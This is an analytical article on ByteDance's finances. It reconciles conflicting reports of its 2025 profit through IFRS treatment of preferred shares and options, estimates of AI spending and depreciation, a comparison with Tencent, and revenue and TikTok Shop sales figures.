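The virtual shares in the Doubao model business get their value from ByteDance's promise to buy them back at a price it sets. They aren't a stake in any company that the holder could sell to someone else. The cash treatment therefore very likely applies, and every increase in the price adds to ByteDance's costs.

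The share price rose from $10 at the first grants to $14.85 in June 2026 and $17.02 by September, 凤凰网 reports. (The article prints the last figure in yuan, but the 14.6% rise it gives only works in dollars.) An employee who received shares at $10 was therefore up 70% within a year. ByteDance also began granting more of the shares, up to about 5% of total pay for some staff. It let employees exchange part of their cash pay for them too, with limits such as 20% or 30% that depend partly on seniority.

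However, the Doubao shares probably added little to ByteDance's costs in 2025. If they are the 300 million shares for AI staff that Ζαφειροπούλου reports, they would be worth $3 billion at $10 each. Even if ByteDance had granted all of them at the start of the fourth quarter, with 25% vesting each year, the charge for those three months would have been about $400 million. By comparison, a 70% fall from $33 billion, the 2024 profit that reporters used in April, is more than $23 billion. The older ByteDance options could have cost far more, but nobody has published a figure for them.

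The Doubao shares are also hard to classify under Li's distinction between accounting items and the business, because an accountant would record them as share-based pay but a manager would include them in the AI budget.

### Whether options belong in the cost of running the business

The exchange of cash for Doubao shares strengthens the objection that options are simply pay. If an engineer who earns 100 in cash swaps 30 of it for Doubao shares, total pay is still 100. But if ByteDance's adjusted profit excludes share-based pay, that profit rises by 30. A measure of profit that rises when staff only change how they are paid is a poor guide to how the business is doing.

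Defenders of the adjustment reply that awards settled in shares take no money out of the company. The awards instead leave existing shareholders with a smaller fraction of it, and this dilution already lowers profit per share. On this view, charging the award against profit as well would count it twice. The reply is weak, because a company could also sell new shares to the public and use the money for salaries. That would dilute shareholders in the same way, and the salaries would still be counted as a cost.

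The company has a better defence for awards settled in cash. In the table above, the second-year charge of 75 includes 50 that arose only because the share price doubled. Someone who wants to know whether the business did worse that year has good reason to exclude the 50, just as they would exclude the revaluation of preferred shares. The company will eventually have to pay that money, which is a reason to show it somewhere, but it has little to do with that year's sales or spending.

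The fairest measure of profit would exclude the revaluation of preferred shares and the part of option costs that comes from changes in the share price, but include the value of the awards when ByteDance granted them. Li excluded all option costs. If ByteDance granted many more awards in 2025 than in 2024, for instance to AI researchers, profit by this measure grew less than in Li's version.

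## Which profit fell, and from what level

Li Liang explained in a reply how ByteDance's profit could fall by one measure and rise by another. Whether that happened in 2025 depends on which measure each published figure used.

| Published | Source | Profit for 2025 | Measure, as stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Bloomberg | about $40 billion in nine months, roughly $50 billion expected for the year | "net income" for the nine months, "profits" for the year |
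| 20 April 2026 | Yang, Caixin and other Chinese outlets | down more than 70% | "net profit"; under IFRS, according to Li Liang |
| 20 April 2026 | Lv | about $9 billion | "net profit", calculated from the 70% fall |
| 20 April 2026 | Li Liang, in The Standard | grew, no amount given | profit without preferred stock and option costs |
| 27 May 2026 | Bloomberg | roughly $50 billion | "profit" |
| 15 September 2026 | The Information | $42 billion, up 27% | "net profit", no accounting rules named |

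Most readers got the $42 billion figure second-hand. 董, IT之家's *因AI投入加大，消息称字节跳动今年上半年利润降至200亿美元* (2026) and 信報's *字節跳動上半年純利據報降 營收按年增30%* all repeat it, along with revenue of about $200 billion, up 29%. Their agreement shows only that they copied these numbers correctly. (Elsewhere, 信報 mistakenly compares ByteDance's revenue for all of 2025 with a Meta figure that 董 gives for the first half of 2026.) None of them says whether the $42 billion includes revaluations of preferred shares or the cost of options.

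In May, five weeks after the April reports, Bloomberg's sources still put ByteDance's 2025 profit at roughly $50 billion. They were explaining how the company would pay for up to $70 billion of capital spending. Revaluing preferred shares uses no cash, so they had good reason to quote a profit figure that excludes the revaluation.

### Everyone started from $33 billion

If The Information's figure of $42 billion is 27% more than the year before, ByteDance earned about $33 billion in 2024 (42 ÷ 1.27 = 33.1). Lv used the same 2024 figure in April to estimate a 2025 profit of $9 billion, a fall of more than 70%.

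The figure of around $33 billion for 2024 net profit dates back at least to Bloomberg's *TikTok Drives ByteDance's 29% Growth While China Business Slows* (2025), which cited people briefed on the results and put revenue at $155 billion. The Information's net margins, which 凤凰网科技 relays in a September article, were 26% in 2023 and 21% in 2024. A 21% margin on $155 billion gives $32.6 billion, in line with Bloomberg's figure. Growth of 29% implies 2023 revenue of about $120 billion, which at a 26% margin gives a profit of about $31 billion. That fits Bloomberg's remark that profit "edged up" in 2024.

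The $33 billion is probably not an IFRS figure, because profit changed too little between 2023 and 2024. ByteDance bought back shares at a valuation of $300 billion in 2022, as ETCentric reported. It used $268 billion in 2023 and $300 billion again in 2024, according to The Standard's *ByteDance to buy back US staff shares at US312b valuation*. If 40% of the company was preferred stock of the kind that IFRS treats as debt, and the accounts valued that stock at these prices, ByteDance would have recorded a gain of about $13 billion in 2023 and a charge of about $13 billion in 2024. That would have made 2024 look $26 billion worse than 2023, but reported profit rose by about $2 billion. The business could have improved by just enough to hide the swing, but that seems unlikely.

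董's article offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It describes the small drop in profit in the first half of 2026 as rare for ByteDance in recent years, which would be odd if profit on the same measure had fallen by more than 70% the year before.

So Lv's $9 billion probably comes from applying an IFRS percentage to a profit calculated on some other measure, and IFRS profit for 2025 could be well below it. For example, if ByteDance earned $20 billion under IFRS in 2024, a fall of more than 70% would leave less than $6 billion. ByteDance's audited 2024 accounts would confirm or refute this inference, because they show the profit from which the 70% fall started.

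### The two halves of 2025

The April reports attributed the fall to spending in the second half of 2025. Nobody has published ByteDance's profit by half-year, but it can be roughly estimated from The Information's figures.

It reported a net profit of about $20 billion for the first half of 2026, down by a single-digit percentage, on revenue of about $120 billion, up around 30%. That growth implies revenue of about $92 billion in the first half of 2025, close to the total of Sacra's figures for the first quarter (more than $43 billion) and the second (roughly $48 billion). Profit in that half was between $20.2 billion, if it later fell by 1%, and $22 billion, if it fell by 9%. Subtracting the first-half figures from the full-year totals gives those for the second half.

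| $ billion | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Full year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 92 | 108 | 200 |
| Net profit, if the 2026 fall was 1% | 20.2 | 21.8 | 42 |
| Net margin | 21.9% | 20.2% | 21% |
| Net profit, if the 2026 fall was 9% | 22.0 | 20.0 | 42 |
| Net margin | 23.8% | 18.6% | 21% |

On these figures, the net margin fell by roughly 2 to 5 percentage points between the two halves. All the inputs are rounded, so the true range is a bit wider.

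Li Liang conceded that the operating margin fell in the second half, which Caixin paraphrases as a slight dip. That description fits a fall of two points but not one of five, which would mean ByteDance kept over a fifth less profit from each dollar of sales than in the first half. Even a five-point fall is far smaller than the April reports implied, since a profit of $9 billion on revenue of $200 billion is a margin of under 5%, about 16 points lower than in 2024. Li's claim that the margin fell less steeply than reported therefore holds at either end of the two-to-five-point range.

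The comparison is imperfect because Li was talking about the operating margin, which is calculated before tax and would have fallen slightly more than the net margin if the tax rate stayed the same. He may also have been comparing the second half of 2025 with the second half of 2024. Some of the drop between halves could be seasonal, because China's biggest shopping festival falls in November and brings heavy marketing costs.

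If ByteDance had kept its first-half margin, it would have earned $2 billion to $6 billion more in the second half. That is a rough estimate of how much AI, the slowdown in Douyin's e-commerce and other pressures together reduced its profit. In Lv's April calculation, profit fell by about $24 billion, from $33 billion to about $9 billion.

On The Information's measure, ByteDance's margin was 21% in 2025, the same as in 2024, even though net profit reportedly fell 70% in 2025. The margin fell sharply in 2024 and again in early 2026. The September article by 凤凰网科技 describes continuing pressure and gives margins for 2023, 2024 and the first half of 2026 (16.7%), but omits 2025.

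Two numbers from ByteDance's half-year accounts would make this arithmetic unnecessary. The company must have prepared something like them, since The Information's sources leaked first-half results.

### Bloomberg's higher figures

Bloomberg's figure of $40 billion for the first nine months of 2025 is hard to reconcile with $42 billion for the whole year. If both are right and use the same measure, ByteDance earned only about $2 billion in the fourth quarter.

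The half-year estimates make this even less likely. If ByteDance earned $20 billion to $22 billion in the first half and $40 billion by the end of September, it earned $18 billion to $20 billion in the third quarter, nearly double its average for the previous two quarters. Revenue averaged about $54 billion a quarter in the second half, so the profit margin would have been about a third or more in the third quarter and about 4% in the fourth. Such a high third-quarter margin is very hard to believe, because the April sources said that AI spending had already jumped that quarter.

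Bloomberg's own figures are more consistent with each other. Profit of $40 billion for the first nine months and $50 billion for the full year leaves $10 billion for the fourth quarter, compared with an average of about $13 billion in each of the first three. Bloomberg's sources apparently already expected in December that profit would be lower in the fourth quarter.

Bloomberg's sources and The Information's were most likely using different measures of profit. The $8 billion gap could be tax. Tax of $8 billion on a pre-tax profit of $50 billion is a rate of 16%, close to the 15% that China charges qualifying high-technology companies. But Bloomberg called its nine-month figure "net income", which normally means profit after tax. The gap could also be the cost of staff options, if The Information's sources deducted it and Bloomberg's did not. In that case, the $42 billion is profit after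 a cost that Li's measure excludes.

One of the figures may also be wrong. The December figure was partly a forecast, and the people who spoke to Bloomberg in May may have repeated a familiar round number. The quarterly results that ByteDance gives its investors would show which of these explanations is right if they specify the profit measure.

Both figures are higher than the $33 billion of 2024, so which one is right matters little to the main dispute. The $42 billion figure deserves more weight because it comes with a growth rate that is consistent with the known 2024 figure.

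### The charge that would reconcile the figures

If the $42 billion excludes both items Li named, preferred shares and options, then their combined cost in 2025 was the difference between that figure and the IFRS profit. That cost would be $33 billion if the IFRS profit was $9 billion.

This estimate is fairly reliable even though Lv's base figure is doubtful. If ByteDance's IFRS profit for 2024 was $33 billion, a fall of more than 70% leaves at most $9.9 billion, so the gap is at least $32 billion. If the 2024 profit was lower, so was the 2025 profit, and the gap is wider, approaching $42 billion if the 2025 profit was close to zero. The gap could exceed $42 billion only if ByteDance made a loss, which nobody reported. It could be below $32 billion only if the IFRS profit for 2024 was above $33 billion, for instance because a lower valuation had produced a gain that year.

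A $33 billion charge can't be ruled out on size alone, because ByteDance recorded a $75.6 billion charge on its convertible securities in 2021. Whether it is realistic for 2025 depends on how much the company's value rose that year and how much of the company is preferred stock that has to be revalued.

### How much ByteDance's value rose

ByteDance sets the price at which it buys back shares from its staff, and that price rose slowly. Yurieff, in *ByteDance Increases Share Price in Latest Employee Buyback*, reported an offer of about $181 a share, which corresponds to the $300 billion valuation of autumn 2024. In March 2025 the company offered its American employees $189.90 a share, which valued it at $315 billion according to Bamboo Works' *ByteDance reaches $315 billion valuation in latest share buyback* and $312 billion according to The Standard. Hu, Zhu and Wu reported in August that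 ByteDance would pay $200.41 a share in an autumn buyback, valuing it at more than $330 billion.

That price lasted until April 2026, when ByteDance raised it to $229.50, according to 凤凰网's *字节调整豆包股价格至17.02美元，并开启现金兑换豆包股窗口* (2026). 钛媒体's *字节跳动4000亿估值回购* equates a later price of $241.35 with a valuation of $400 billion, so $229.50 implies a valuation of about $380 billion.

Prices among outside investors rose much faster. According to Yurieff, trades between investors valued ByteDance at close to $230 billion around the time of the $181 offer. Sacra gives a figure of $215 billion for January 2025, when a US law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US operations or face a ban. KrASIA's *General Atlantic sells ByteDance stake* gives private-market valuations of $400 billion for the second quarter of 2025 and $500 billion for December.

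The best-documented deal of the year took place on 19 November, when Capital Today, a Chinese venture firm, outbid several others for a block of ByteDance shares owned by Bank of China Group Investment, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance's Valuation Soars to $480 Billion in Share Auction* (2025). The block's original price was roughly $200 million, which valued ByteDance at $360 billion, and the bidding raised that valuation by a third, to $480 billion. General Atlantic's sale of a stake at a $550 billion valuation, which Wang and Wu reported in February 2026, came too late to set the value at the end of 2025.

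In about a year, outside investors went from paying less than ByteDance's own price to paying about 45% more. An estimate of the 2025 charge depends heavily on whether the accounts were based on ByteDance's prices or the investors'.

A company's offer to its own staff is poor evidence of fair value, because most staff have few other ways to sell their shares. The November auction is better evidence, but it covered less than 0.1% of the company, and the winning bidder in an auction is the one who values the shares most highly. A valuer could reasonably have put the company's value well below $480 billion.

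The starting value is also uncertain. The Standard reports that by March 2025, SoftBank, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price had each raised their internal valuations of ByteDance to more than $400 billion. If the valuation in ByteDance's accounts was already that high at the end of 2024, much of the rise happened before 2025.

### How much preferred stock the charge requires

Dividing the $33 billion by the rise in value gives the share of the company that would have to be revalued preferred stock. The results vary widely.

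| Value at the start of 2025 | Value at the end of 2025 | Rise, $ billion | Share needed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| $300 billion (autumn 2024 buyback) | $330 billion (autumn 2025 buyback) | 30 | 110% |
| $315 billion (March 2025 buyback) | $380 billion (April 2026 staff price) | 65 | 51% |
| $400 billion (investors' own estimates) | $480 billion (November auction) | 80 | 41% |
| $315 billion (March 2025 buyback) | $480 billion (November auction) | 165 | 20% |
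| $215 billion (January 2025 trades) | $500 billion (December valuation) | 285 | 12% |

A share of 110% is impossible, so if the accounts had followed the buyback prices of autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, preferred shares alone could not have produced a charge of $33 billion. Options would have had to supply a large part of it. For Li's explanation to hold, the accounts almost certainly used a value for the end of 2025 that was higher than the autumn buyback price.

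The other rows are all possible in principle, because each requires a smaller stake than the roughly 60% of ByteDance that global investors own. The upper limit may be slightly higher, since Sacra groups some Chinese investors with the founders in another 20%. If any of the $33 billion came from options, the required stake is also smaller. With $5 billion of option costs, for example, 51% becomes 43% and 20% becomes 17%.

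ByteDance's earlier losses help narrow the range. It recorded nearly $120 billion in charges on its convertible securities over 2020 and 2021, and Sacra puts its peak 2021 market value at $400 billion. Even if ByteDance had gained all $400 billion in those two years, the securities would have had to make up about 30% of the company to produce those charges. It was already worth a great deal before 2020, so the real share was probably higher.

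If such stock still made up 30% to 60% of ByteDance in 2025, a $33 billion charge would require the company's value to rise by $55 billion to $110 billion, from $315 billion to between $370 billion and $425 billion at the end of the year. The $380 billion implied by the April 2026 staff price is within this range, but the $480 billion from the auction is well above it. At $480 billion, even a 30% share would produce a charge of about $50 billion and turn a $42 billion profit into a loss.

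This estimate is an inference built on other inferences. ByteDance may have converted or bought back some of the securities since 2021, which would lower their share of the company's value and make a higher valuation possible. Some of them may have been convertible bonds. But the numbers fit together without strained assumptions. If roughly half of ByteDance's value was in revalued preferred stock, and the company was valued near the price it offered its own staff a few months later, it would have recorded about the charge needed for Li's account to be correct.

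The timing could also explain why the April sources blamed AI. They placed the fall in profit in the second half of 2025, and the outside evidence for a much higher valuation appeared in November. ByteDance may also revalue its preferred shares only when it prepares its annual accounts, which would put the whole charge in the fourth quarter. Someone who saw net profit collapse that quarter and knew that AI spending was rising fast could easily have assumed that the spending caused the fall.

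The notes to ByteDance's consolidated accounts for 2025 would show the size of the charge. When a company estimates the value of a liability, IFRS requires a table showing the opening balance, the change charged to profit and the closing balance, along with the main assumptions behind the valuation. A separate note gives the year's expense for share-based pay. ByteDance's auditors have presumably checked both notes, but the company does not have to publish them unless it lists its shares.

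## How much of the fall AI spending can explain

ByteDance's capital spending in 2025 came to about 150 billion yuan ($21 billion), according to two people who spoke to the Financial Times that December (relayed in Zhang and Xing, 2025, *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*). Reporters calculated in April that profit fell by $24 billion, from $33 billion to about $9 billion. So ByteDance's entire capital budget was smaller than the drop, and only part of that budget counted as a cost in 2025.

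### What the $21 billion bought

The $21 billion figure may be ByteDance's original budget rather than what it spent. It is close to the plan for over 150 billion yuan that Reuters reported in January 2025, carried in The Star's *ByteDance plans US$20bil capex in 2025, mostly on AI, sources say* (2025), and actual spending rarely matches a plan that closely. Asia Tech Review's later *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026* (2026) puts 2025 capital spending higher, at around $25 billion. Bloomberg described a budget of up to $70 billion as more than double the 2025 level, which implies that 2025 spending was below $35 billion.

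Under the January plan, ByteDance would spend about half of the money abroad, mainly on data centres and networking equipment. The Reuters sources expected the chipmakers Huawei, Cambricon and Nvidia to benefit most.

The reports on chip spending conflict. Rajan (2025) cites a South China Morning Post figure of roughly 85 billion yuan for Nvidia chips in 2025. But SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025), citing the Financial Times, gives 85 billion yuan as the budget for AI processors in 2026. One report may have the wrong year. If the figure is for 2025, chips made up 57% of the total. Nobody has published a breakdown of what ByteDance bought.

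### One year's depreciation

How much this spending reduced profit in 2025 depends on the price of the equipment, how many years ByteDance expects it to last, and how much of the year it was in use.

**charge in 2025 = price ÷ years of life × fraction of 2025 in use**

With a five-year life, $21 billion of equipment adds $4.2 billion a year in depreciation. The 2025 charge would reach that amount only if every machine had been running on 1 January. If the machines entered service evenly through the year, the average one ran for six months and the charge was $2.1 billion. If they all entered service evenly between July and December, the average one ran for three months and the charge was about $1 billion.

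These amounts are 18%, 9% and 4% of the $24 billion fall. The April sources said AI spending jumped in the third and fourth quarters, so the lowest figure seems to fit their account best.

ByteDance hasn't said how long it expects its chips to last. Three years would be a cautious assumption if it expects each new generation to make the last one uneconomic, but six would be reasonable if it moves old chips to lighter work.

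| Assumed life | In use all year, $ billion | Entered service evenly through 2025, $ billion | Entered service evenly in second half, $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 years | 7.0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 years | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 years | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 years | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Even the largest number in the table is less than a third of the fall, and it assumes both the shortest asset life and a delivery date that contradicts the April reports. The table also somewhat overstates depreciation. It treats data-centre buildings as if they wore out as fast as chips, and it includes equipment that was still waiting for a building or a power connection at the end of the year, which doesn't depreciate until it is ready for use. But ByteDance may have spent more than $21 billion. At Bloomberg's ceiling of $35 billion, the charge for five-year equipment that entered service evenly through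 2025 would be $3.5 billion.

Even if ByteDance had ignored accounting rules and charged the full $21 billion against profit at once, that would have been $3 billion less than the fall in profit. The gap would be larger after tax, because costs also lower the tax bill. At a tax rate of 15%, $21 billion of extra costs reduces net profit by about $18 billion. ByteDance's revenue was also growing by more than a quarter, so without new costs its profit would presumably have risen above $33 billion, and AI spending would have had to offset that increase as well.

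The $24 billion estimate of the fall is doubtful, because it probably comes from applying a percentage from the IFRS accounts to a 2024 profit measured some other way. If 2024 profit was lower under IFRS, AI spending could explain a larger share of the fall. If it was, say, $20 billion, a 70% fall would be $14 billion, which is less than a year's capital spending. Depreciation of $2.1 billion would still explain only 15% of that fall.

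### Costs that reduce profit immediately

The April sources could fairly answer that they blamed AI investment in general, not only chips and buildings, and that a company charges many AI costs against profit in the year it incurs them. But those costs help explain the fall in profit only to the extent that they rose. If ByteDance spent $5 billion on something in both 2024 and 2025, for example, that spending did not lower profit from one year to the next.

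Depreciation on earlier purchases is the easiest of these costs to estimate. Analysts at Zheshang Securities, a Chinese broker, put ByteDance's 2024 capital spending at 80 billion yuan ($11 billion), according to Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom* (2024). If that equipment entered service evenly through 2024 and lasts five years, its depreciation was $1.1 billion in 2024 and $2.2 billion in 2025, when all of it was in use for the full year. The extra $1.1 billion brings the total rise in depreciation to about $3.2 billion. The most generous assumptions, capital spending of $35 billion in 2025 and a three-year life for all equipment, give a rise of nearly $8 billion.

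Rented computing power is the most plausible explanation for the rest. Zhang and Xing write that ByteDance was spending billions of dollars on leasing data centres abroad because this gave it legal access to Nvidia chips that it couldn't buy for use in China. They add that companies typically record such leases as operating expenses. IFRS instead treats many long leases like purchases, but this makes little difference here, because a year's rent pays for a year's use and so reduces that year's profit by roughly the same amount under either treatment.

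The known contracts don't show whether "billions" means two or twelve. The Information reports that ByteDance rented Nvidia's best chips from Oracle, the American software and cloud company, but gives no price. Tom's Hardware reports that Aolani Cloud has leased Nvidia servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025 (*China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*). Aolani had about $100 million of hardware when it was planning a much larger cluster for ByteDance, so ByteDance probably paid Aolani tens of millions of dollars in rent in 2025.

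A very large rent bill would also imply a very large number of machines. To recover the price of its servers within three years, an owner must charge about a third of that price each year, plus electricity and profit. At that rate, a year's rent of $10 billion would cover the use of hardware worth well over $20 billion, about as much as ByteDance's whole capital budget for 2025. ByteDance may have rented on that scale, but it would have been one of the world's biggest renters of chips, and someone would probably have reported it.

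No one has published ByteDance's electricity bill either, but a rough calculation shows it can't be decisive. Zhang and Xing give a price of around $20,000 for an Nvidia H200, one of the chips ByteDance hoped to buy. At that price, 85 billion yuan buys about 600,000 chips. If each one uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running all of them non-stop for a year costs about $630 million. If the chips were cheaper, the same money would buy more of them and the bill would be higher, but even three times that bill would be under $2 billion.

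AI researchers are highly paid, but their pay is unlikely to add up to tens of billions of dollars. ByteDance would have needed almost 700 more people at $14.6 million a year each, the amount Li Liang denied it was paying one recruit, to add $10 billion to its costs. Thousands of engineers on ordinary salaries could plausibly add a billion or two. ByteDance's research and development budget for 2025 is unknown, and the last detailed figure is $14.6 billion for the whole company in 2021.

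There is also no source for how much ByteDance spent on promoting Doubao in 2025. In 2021, it spent $19.2 billion on selling and marketing across all its products. An increase of $5 billion for one free app would have been very large, but ByteDance could have afforded it.

Hardware could reduce profit by a huge amount in a single quarter only if ByteDance wrote down equipment that had lost its usefulness. On the five-year assumption, the equipment it bought in 2024 and 2025 would have been worth about $27 billion in its accounts at the end of 2025. To lose $10 billion, the company would have had to write off more than a third of that value. Nobody has reported such a write-down, and it would fit badly with the claim by Lv's source that ByteDance was short of computing power.

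Even if depreciation rose by $8 billion, these other costs would have had to rise by $16 billion to produce the $24 billion fall, and by more after allowing for tax. That increase is larger than ByteDance's research and development budget in 2021, and most of it would have had to come within six months. Too few figures exist to rule this out by adding up costs.

All the usual measures of profit, adjusted or not, deduct depreciation, rent, electricity, salaries and marketing. If ByteDance really earned the $42 billion that 董 relays, it did so after paying these costs for AI, so they cannot explain why another measure of profit came to only $9 billion. Share-based pay is the exception, because an adjusted figure may leave it out, so awards to AI staff could account for some of the gap.

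AI could still have noticeably affected the business. The half-year estimates suggest that ByteDance earned $2 billion to $6 billion less in the second half of 2025 than it would have at its first-half margin. Depreciation on new equipment would have been about $1 billion higher than in the first half, whether the equipment arrived throughout the year or only after June. Rent, pay and the slowdown in Douyin's e-commerce could easily account for the rest of the shortfall.

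### Tencent's profit with and without its AI products

Tencent's results for the third quarter of 2026 show how a large increase in AI spending affects the profit of a company similar to ByteDance. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and competes with ByteDance in AI. It is listed in Hong Kong, so it has to publish its accounts. It also reports what its operating profit would have been without its new AI products, mainly its Hy models, the Yuanbao chatbot, the CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy assistants, and Xiaowei.

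| Billion yuan | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 192.9 | 207.3 |
| Capital spending | 13.0 | 81.4 |
| Depreciation of equipment and property | 7.3 | 12.0 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 72.6 | 68.1 |
| Adjusted operating profit without new AI products | about 77 | 83.3 |
| Effect of new AI products | about −4.6 | −15.2 |

Tencent reported 83.3 billion yuan, up 8% from a year earlier, which implies about 77 billion yuan for 2025.

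Tencent's capital spending over three months was more than half of what ByteDance reportedly spent in all of 2025, and over six times Tencent's own level a year before. Tencent's adjusted operating profit fell by 6%. Its new AI products reduced that profit by 15.2 billion yuan, or 18% of what it would have been without them. That is a serious cost, but far smaller than the reported 70% fall in ByteDance's net profit.

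We can also use Tencent's accounts to check the depreciation estimate for ByteDance. Tencent's capital spending was 106.6 billion yuan higher in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, while depreciation of its equipment and property was 11.2 billion yuan higher, or about a tenth of the increase in capital spending. At that rate, the rise in ByteDance's capital spending from 80 billion yuan in 2024 to 150 billion in 2025 would have added about $1 billion to its costs, so the earlier estimate of $3.2 billion looks high.

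Tencent's results support one of the April sources' points, that costs that reduce profit immediately can exceed depreciation. Its research and development expense rose by about 9.6 billion yuan from the third quarter of 2025, roughly twice the rise in depreciation. Tencent attributes the increase to upgrading its models and adding AI to its products. The two figures overlap, since research expense normally includes depreciation on the machines that researchers use. Marketing expense rose by only 0.7 billion yuan, mainly to promote AI products such as WorkBuddy.

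The drag on Tencent's profit from new AI products grew by about 10.7 billion yuan in a year, or 5% of its revenue. A proportional increase at ByteDance, which had $200 billion in revenue, would be around $10 billion, or about $5.5 billion if the effect lasted only for the second half of 2025. To account for the whole $24 billion fall, AI costs would have had to rise by at least 12% of ByteDance's revenue, more than double the 5% at Tencent.

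This comparison could understate or overstate how much of the fall AI spending explains. Tencent decides which products count as "new AI products", and the 15.2 billion yuan is their net effect after any revenue they bring in. The figure probably excludes much of the AI that runs inside older services such as advertising, where Tencent's gross margin fell from 57% to 52%, partly because of AI running costs. Doubao may also have been a heavier burden for ByteDance than Yuanbao and WorkBuddy were for Tencent. But Tencent's figures come from late 2026, when it was spending much more on AI than in 2025, so the scaled-up estimate could just as well be too high.

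AI had a much larger effect on Tencent's cash. At the end of September 2025 the company had 102.4 billion yuan more in cash than in debt, and a year later it had 13.7 billion more in debt than in cash. Free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after capital spending, turned negative, according to Telecompaper's *Tencent Q3 revenues rise 8%*. 韦 (2026), in *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流*, attributes the weakness to large advance payments for computing power. Such a payment uses cash immediately but becomes a cost only when the supplier delivers. If ByteDance's insiders were thinking of cash when they described the burden of AI, their account of the second half of 2025 could be accurate without explaining the fall in net profit.

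Tencent's net profit was a poor guide to how its business was doing. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, its operating profit fell by 12% as research costs rose, but its net profit rose by 12%. Net profit includes Tencent's share of the results of companies in which it holds stakes. That share was a loss of 10 billion yuan in the second quarter, mainly because one unlisted company had revalued its convertible preferred shares, and a profit of 4.5 billion yuan in the third.

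## Revenue in 2025: TikTok Shop, overseas markets and Douyin

ByteDance's total revenue grew almost as fast in 2025 as it had the year before. But Li Liang named slower growth in Douyin's e-commerce as one reason for the lower operating margin in late 2025.

The April sources put revenue growth in 2025 at nearly 50% overseas and about 20% in China. According to Bloomberg, $39 billion of ByteDance's $155 billion in revenue in 2024 came from abroad. These figures allow an estimate of revenue in 2025, and Bloomberg's growth rates for 2024 allow one for 2023.

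| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Overseas | 24 | 39 | 58.5 | 63% | 50% |
| China | 96 | 116 | 139 | 21% | 20% |
| Total | 120 | 155 | 198 | 29% | 28% |

The $198 billion total is close to the $200 billion that 董 relays from The Information. Different reporters published the growth rates in April and the total in September, so the agreement gives the figures some support.

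Overseas revenue grew fast but more slowly than in 2024, while growth in China hardly changed. The Chinese business is much larger, so it still added more revenue, about $23 billion compared with $20 billion overseas.

These figures put the overseas share at just under 30%. Caixin's report puts it above 30%, which would require overseas growth slightly above 50%. The commentary on 虎嗅网 assumes growth at that rate, with overseas revenue of about $60 billion. The differences are small and could be due to rounding.

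The lower figure of $186 billion for 2025, which 凤凰网 was still repeating in August 2026, is an old forecast. EMARKETER's *TikTok drives ByteDance to within $1 billion of Meta in 2025*, citing Bloomberg, gave it as the revenue ByteDance expected, 20% more than in 2024. If overseas revenue rose by 50%, a total of $186 billion would mean growth of only 10% in China, half the rate the April sources reported.

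Public accounts support part of the overseas figure, though they cover only about a sixth of ByteDance's overseas revenue. Revenue at TikTok's company for Britain, Europe and Latin America grew by 38% in 2024, to $6.3 billion, according to EMARKETER's *TikTok non-US revenues surge 38% despite headwinds*. It grew by about 46% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *TikTok's European division posts its first profit* (2026). The company's first profit was almost $452 million before interest and tax, after an operating loss of $485 million in 2024. It made this profit despite setting aside more than $1 billion for legal cases and fines.

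### How big TikTok Shop is

KrASIA reports that 36Kr's sources called TikTok's e-commerce business the main driver of overseas growth. They said the value of goods sold on TikTok Shop, its GMV, rose by nearly 70% in 2025. In *TikTok Shop GMV nears $100 billion in 2025, sources say*, Xiao cites people familiar with the matter who put GMV at almost $100 billion from about 400 million active buyers, or roughly $250 each. They also ranked TikTok Shop fifth among major e-commerce companies, behind Amazon, Walmart, Shopee and eBay. They must have left out China's own platforms, because Douyin alone sells about six times as much as TikTok Shop.

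Momentum Works, a research and venture-building firm, gives a much lower estimate in *TikTok Shop U.S. GMV grew 68% to reach US$15.1B in 2025*, which puts global GMV at $64.3 billion, up 94%.

| | Insiders' figures | Momentum Works |
|---|---:|---:|
| GMV in 2025, $ billion | almost 100 | 64.3 |
| Growth | nearly 70% | 94% |
| Implied GMV in 2024, $ billion | about 59 | about 33 |
| Implied increase, $ billion | about 41 | about 31 |

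Tokopedia, the Indonesian shopping platform that TikTok controls, could explain only about a quarter of the gap. In Southeast Asia, TikTok Shop sold $45.6 billion of goods and Shopee $83.2 billion, according to Index.vn's *Competition between TikTok Shop and Shopee intensifies*, which draws on Momentum Works. TikTok Shop and Tokopedia together reached 65.7% of Shopee's total, or about $55 billion, so Tokopedia sold about $9 billion.

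The insiders' own figures don't fit together very well either. They said fourth-quarter GMV "exceeded $25 billion", helped by Black Friday. A business growing steadily at 70% a year makes about 30% of its annual sales in the last quarter, even without a holiday boost, so $25 billion in the quarter implies about $83 billion for the year. "Exceeded $25 billion" could mean $30 billion, which would fit a total of $100 billion, but $100 billion is probably the top of the plausible range.

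Both sets of figures describe very fast growth. The regional results show where it came from:

- **Southeast Asia** supplied most of it. TikTok Shop's GMV there doubled from $22.6 billion, while the whole market grew by 23% to $157.6 billion, according to Yicai's *SE Asia's E-Commerce Sites See GMV Jump 23% to Over USD157.6 Billion*. TikTok Shop and Shopee together gained about $10 billion more than the market did, so the other platforms must have shrunk. Tokopedia was one of those others, and some of TikTok Shop's gain may be sales that simply moved from one ByteDance platform to another.
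- **The United States** reached $15.1 billion, up 68% by Momentum Works' count. KrASIA cites an EMARKETER figure of 108%. Momentum Works counted 803,500 American stores, more than half of which sold nothing, while just over 2,000 sold more than $1 million each. Live broadcasts made up only 14% of sales.
- **Europe** is a newer market outside Britain. TikTok Shop opened in Spain and Ireland in late 2024 and in France, Germany and Italy in 2025, according to Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*.
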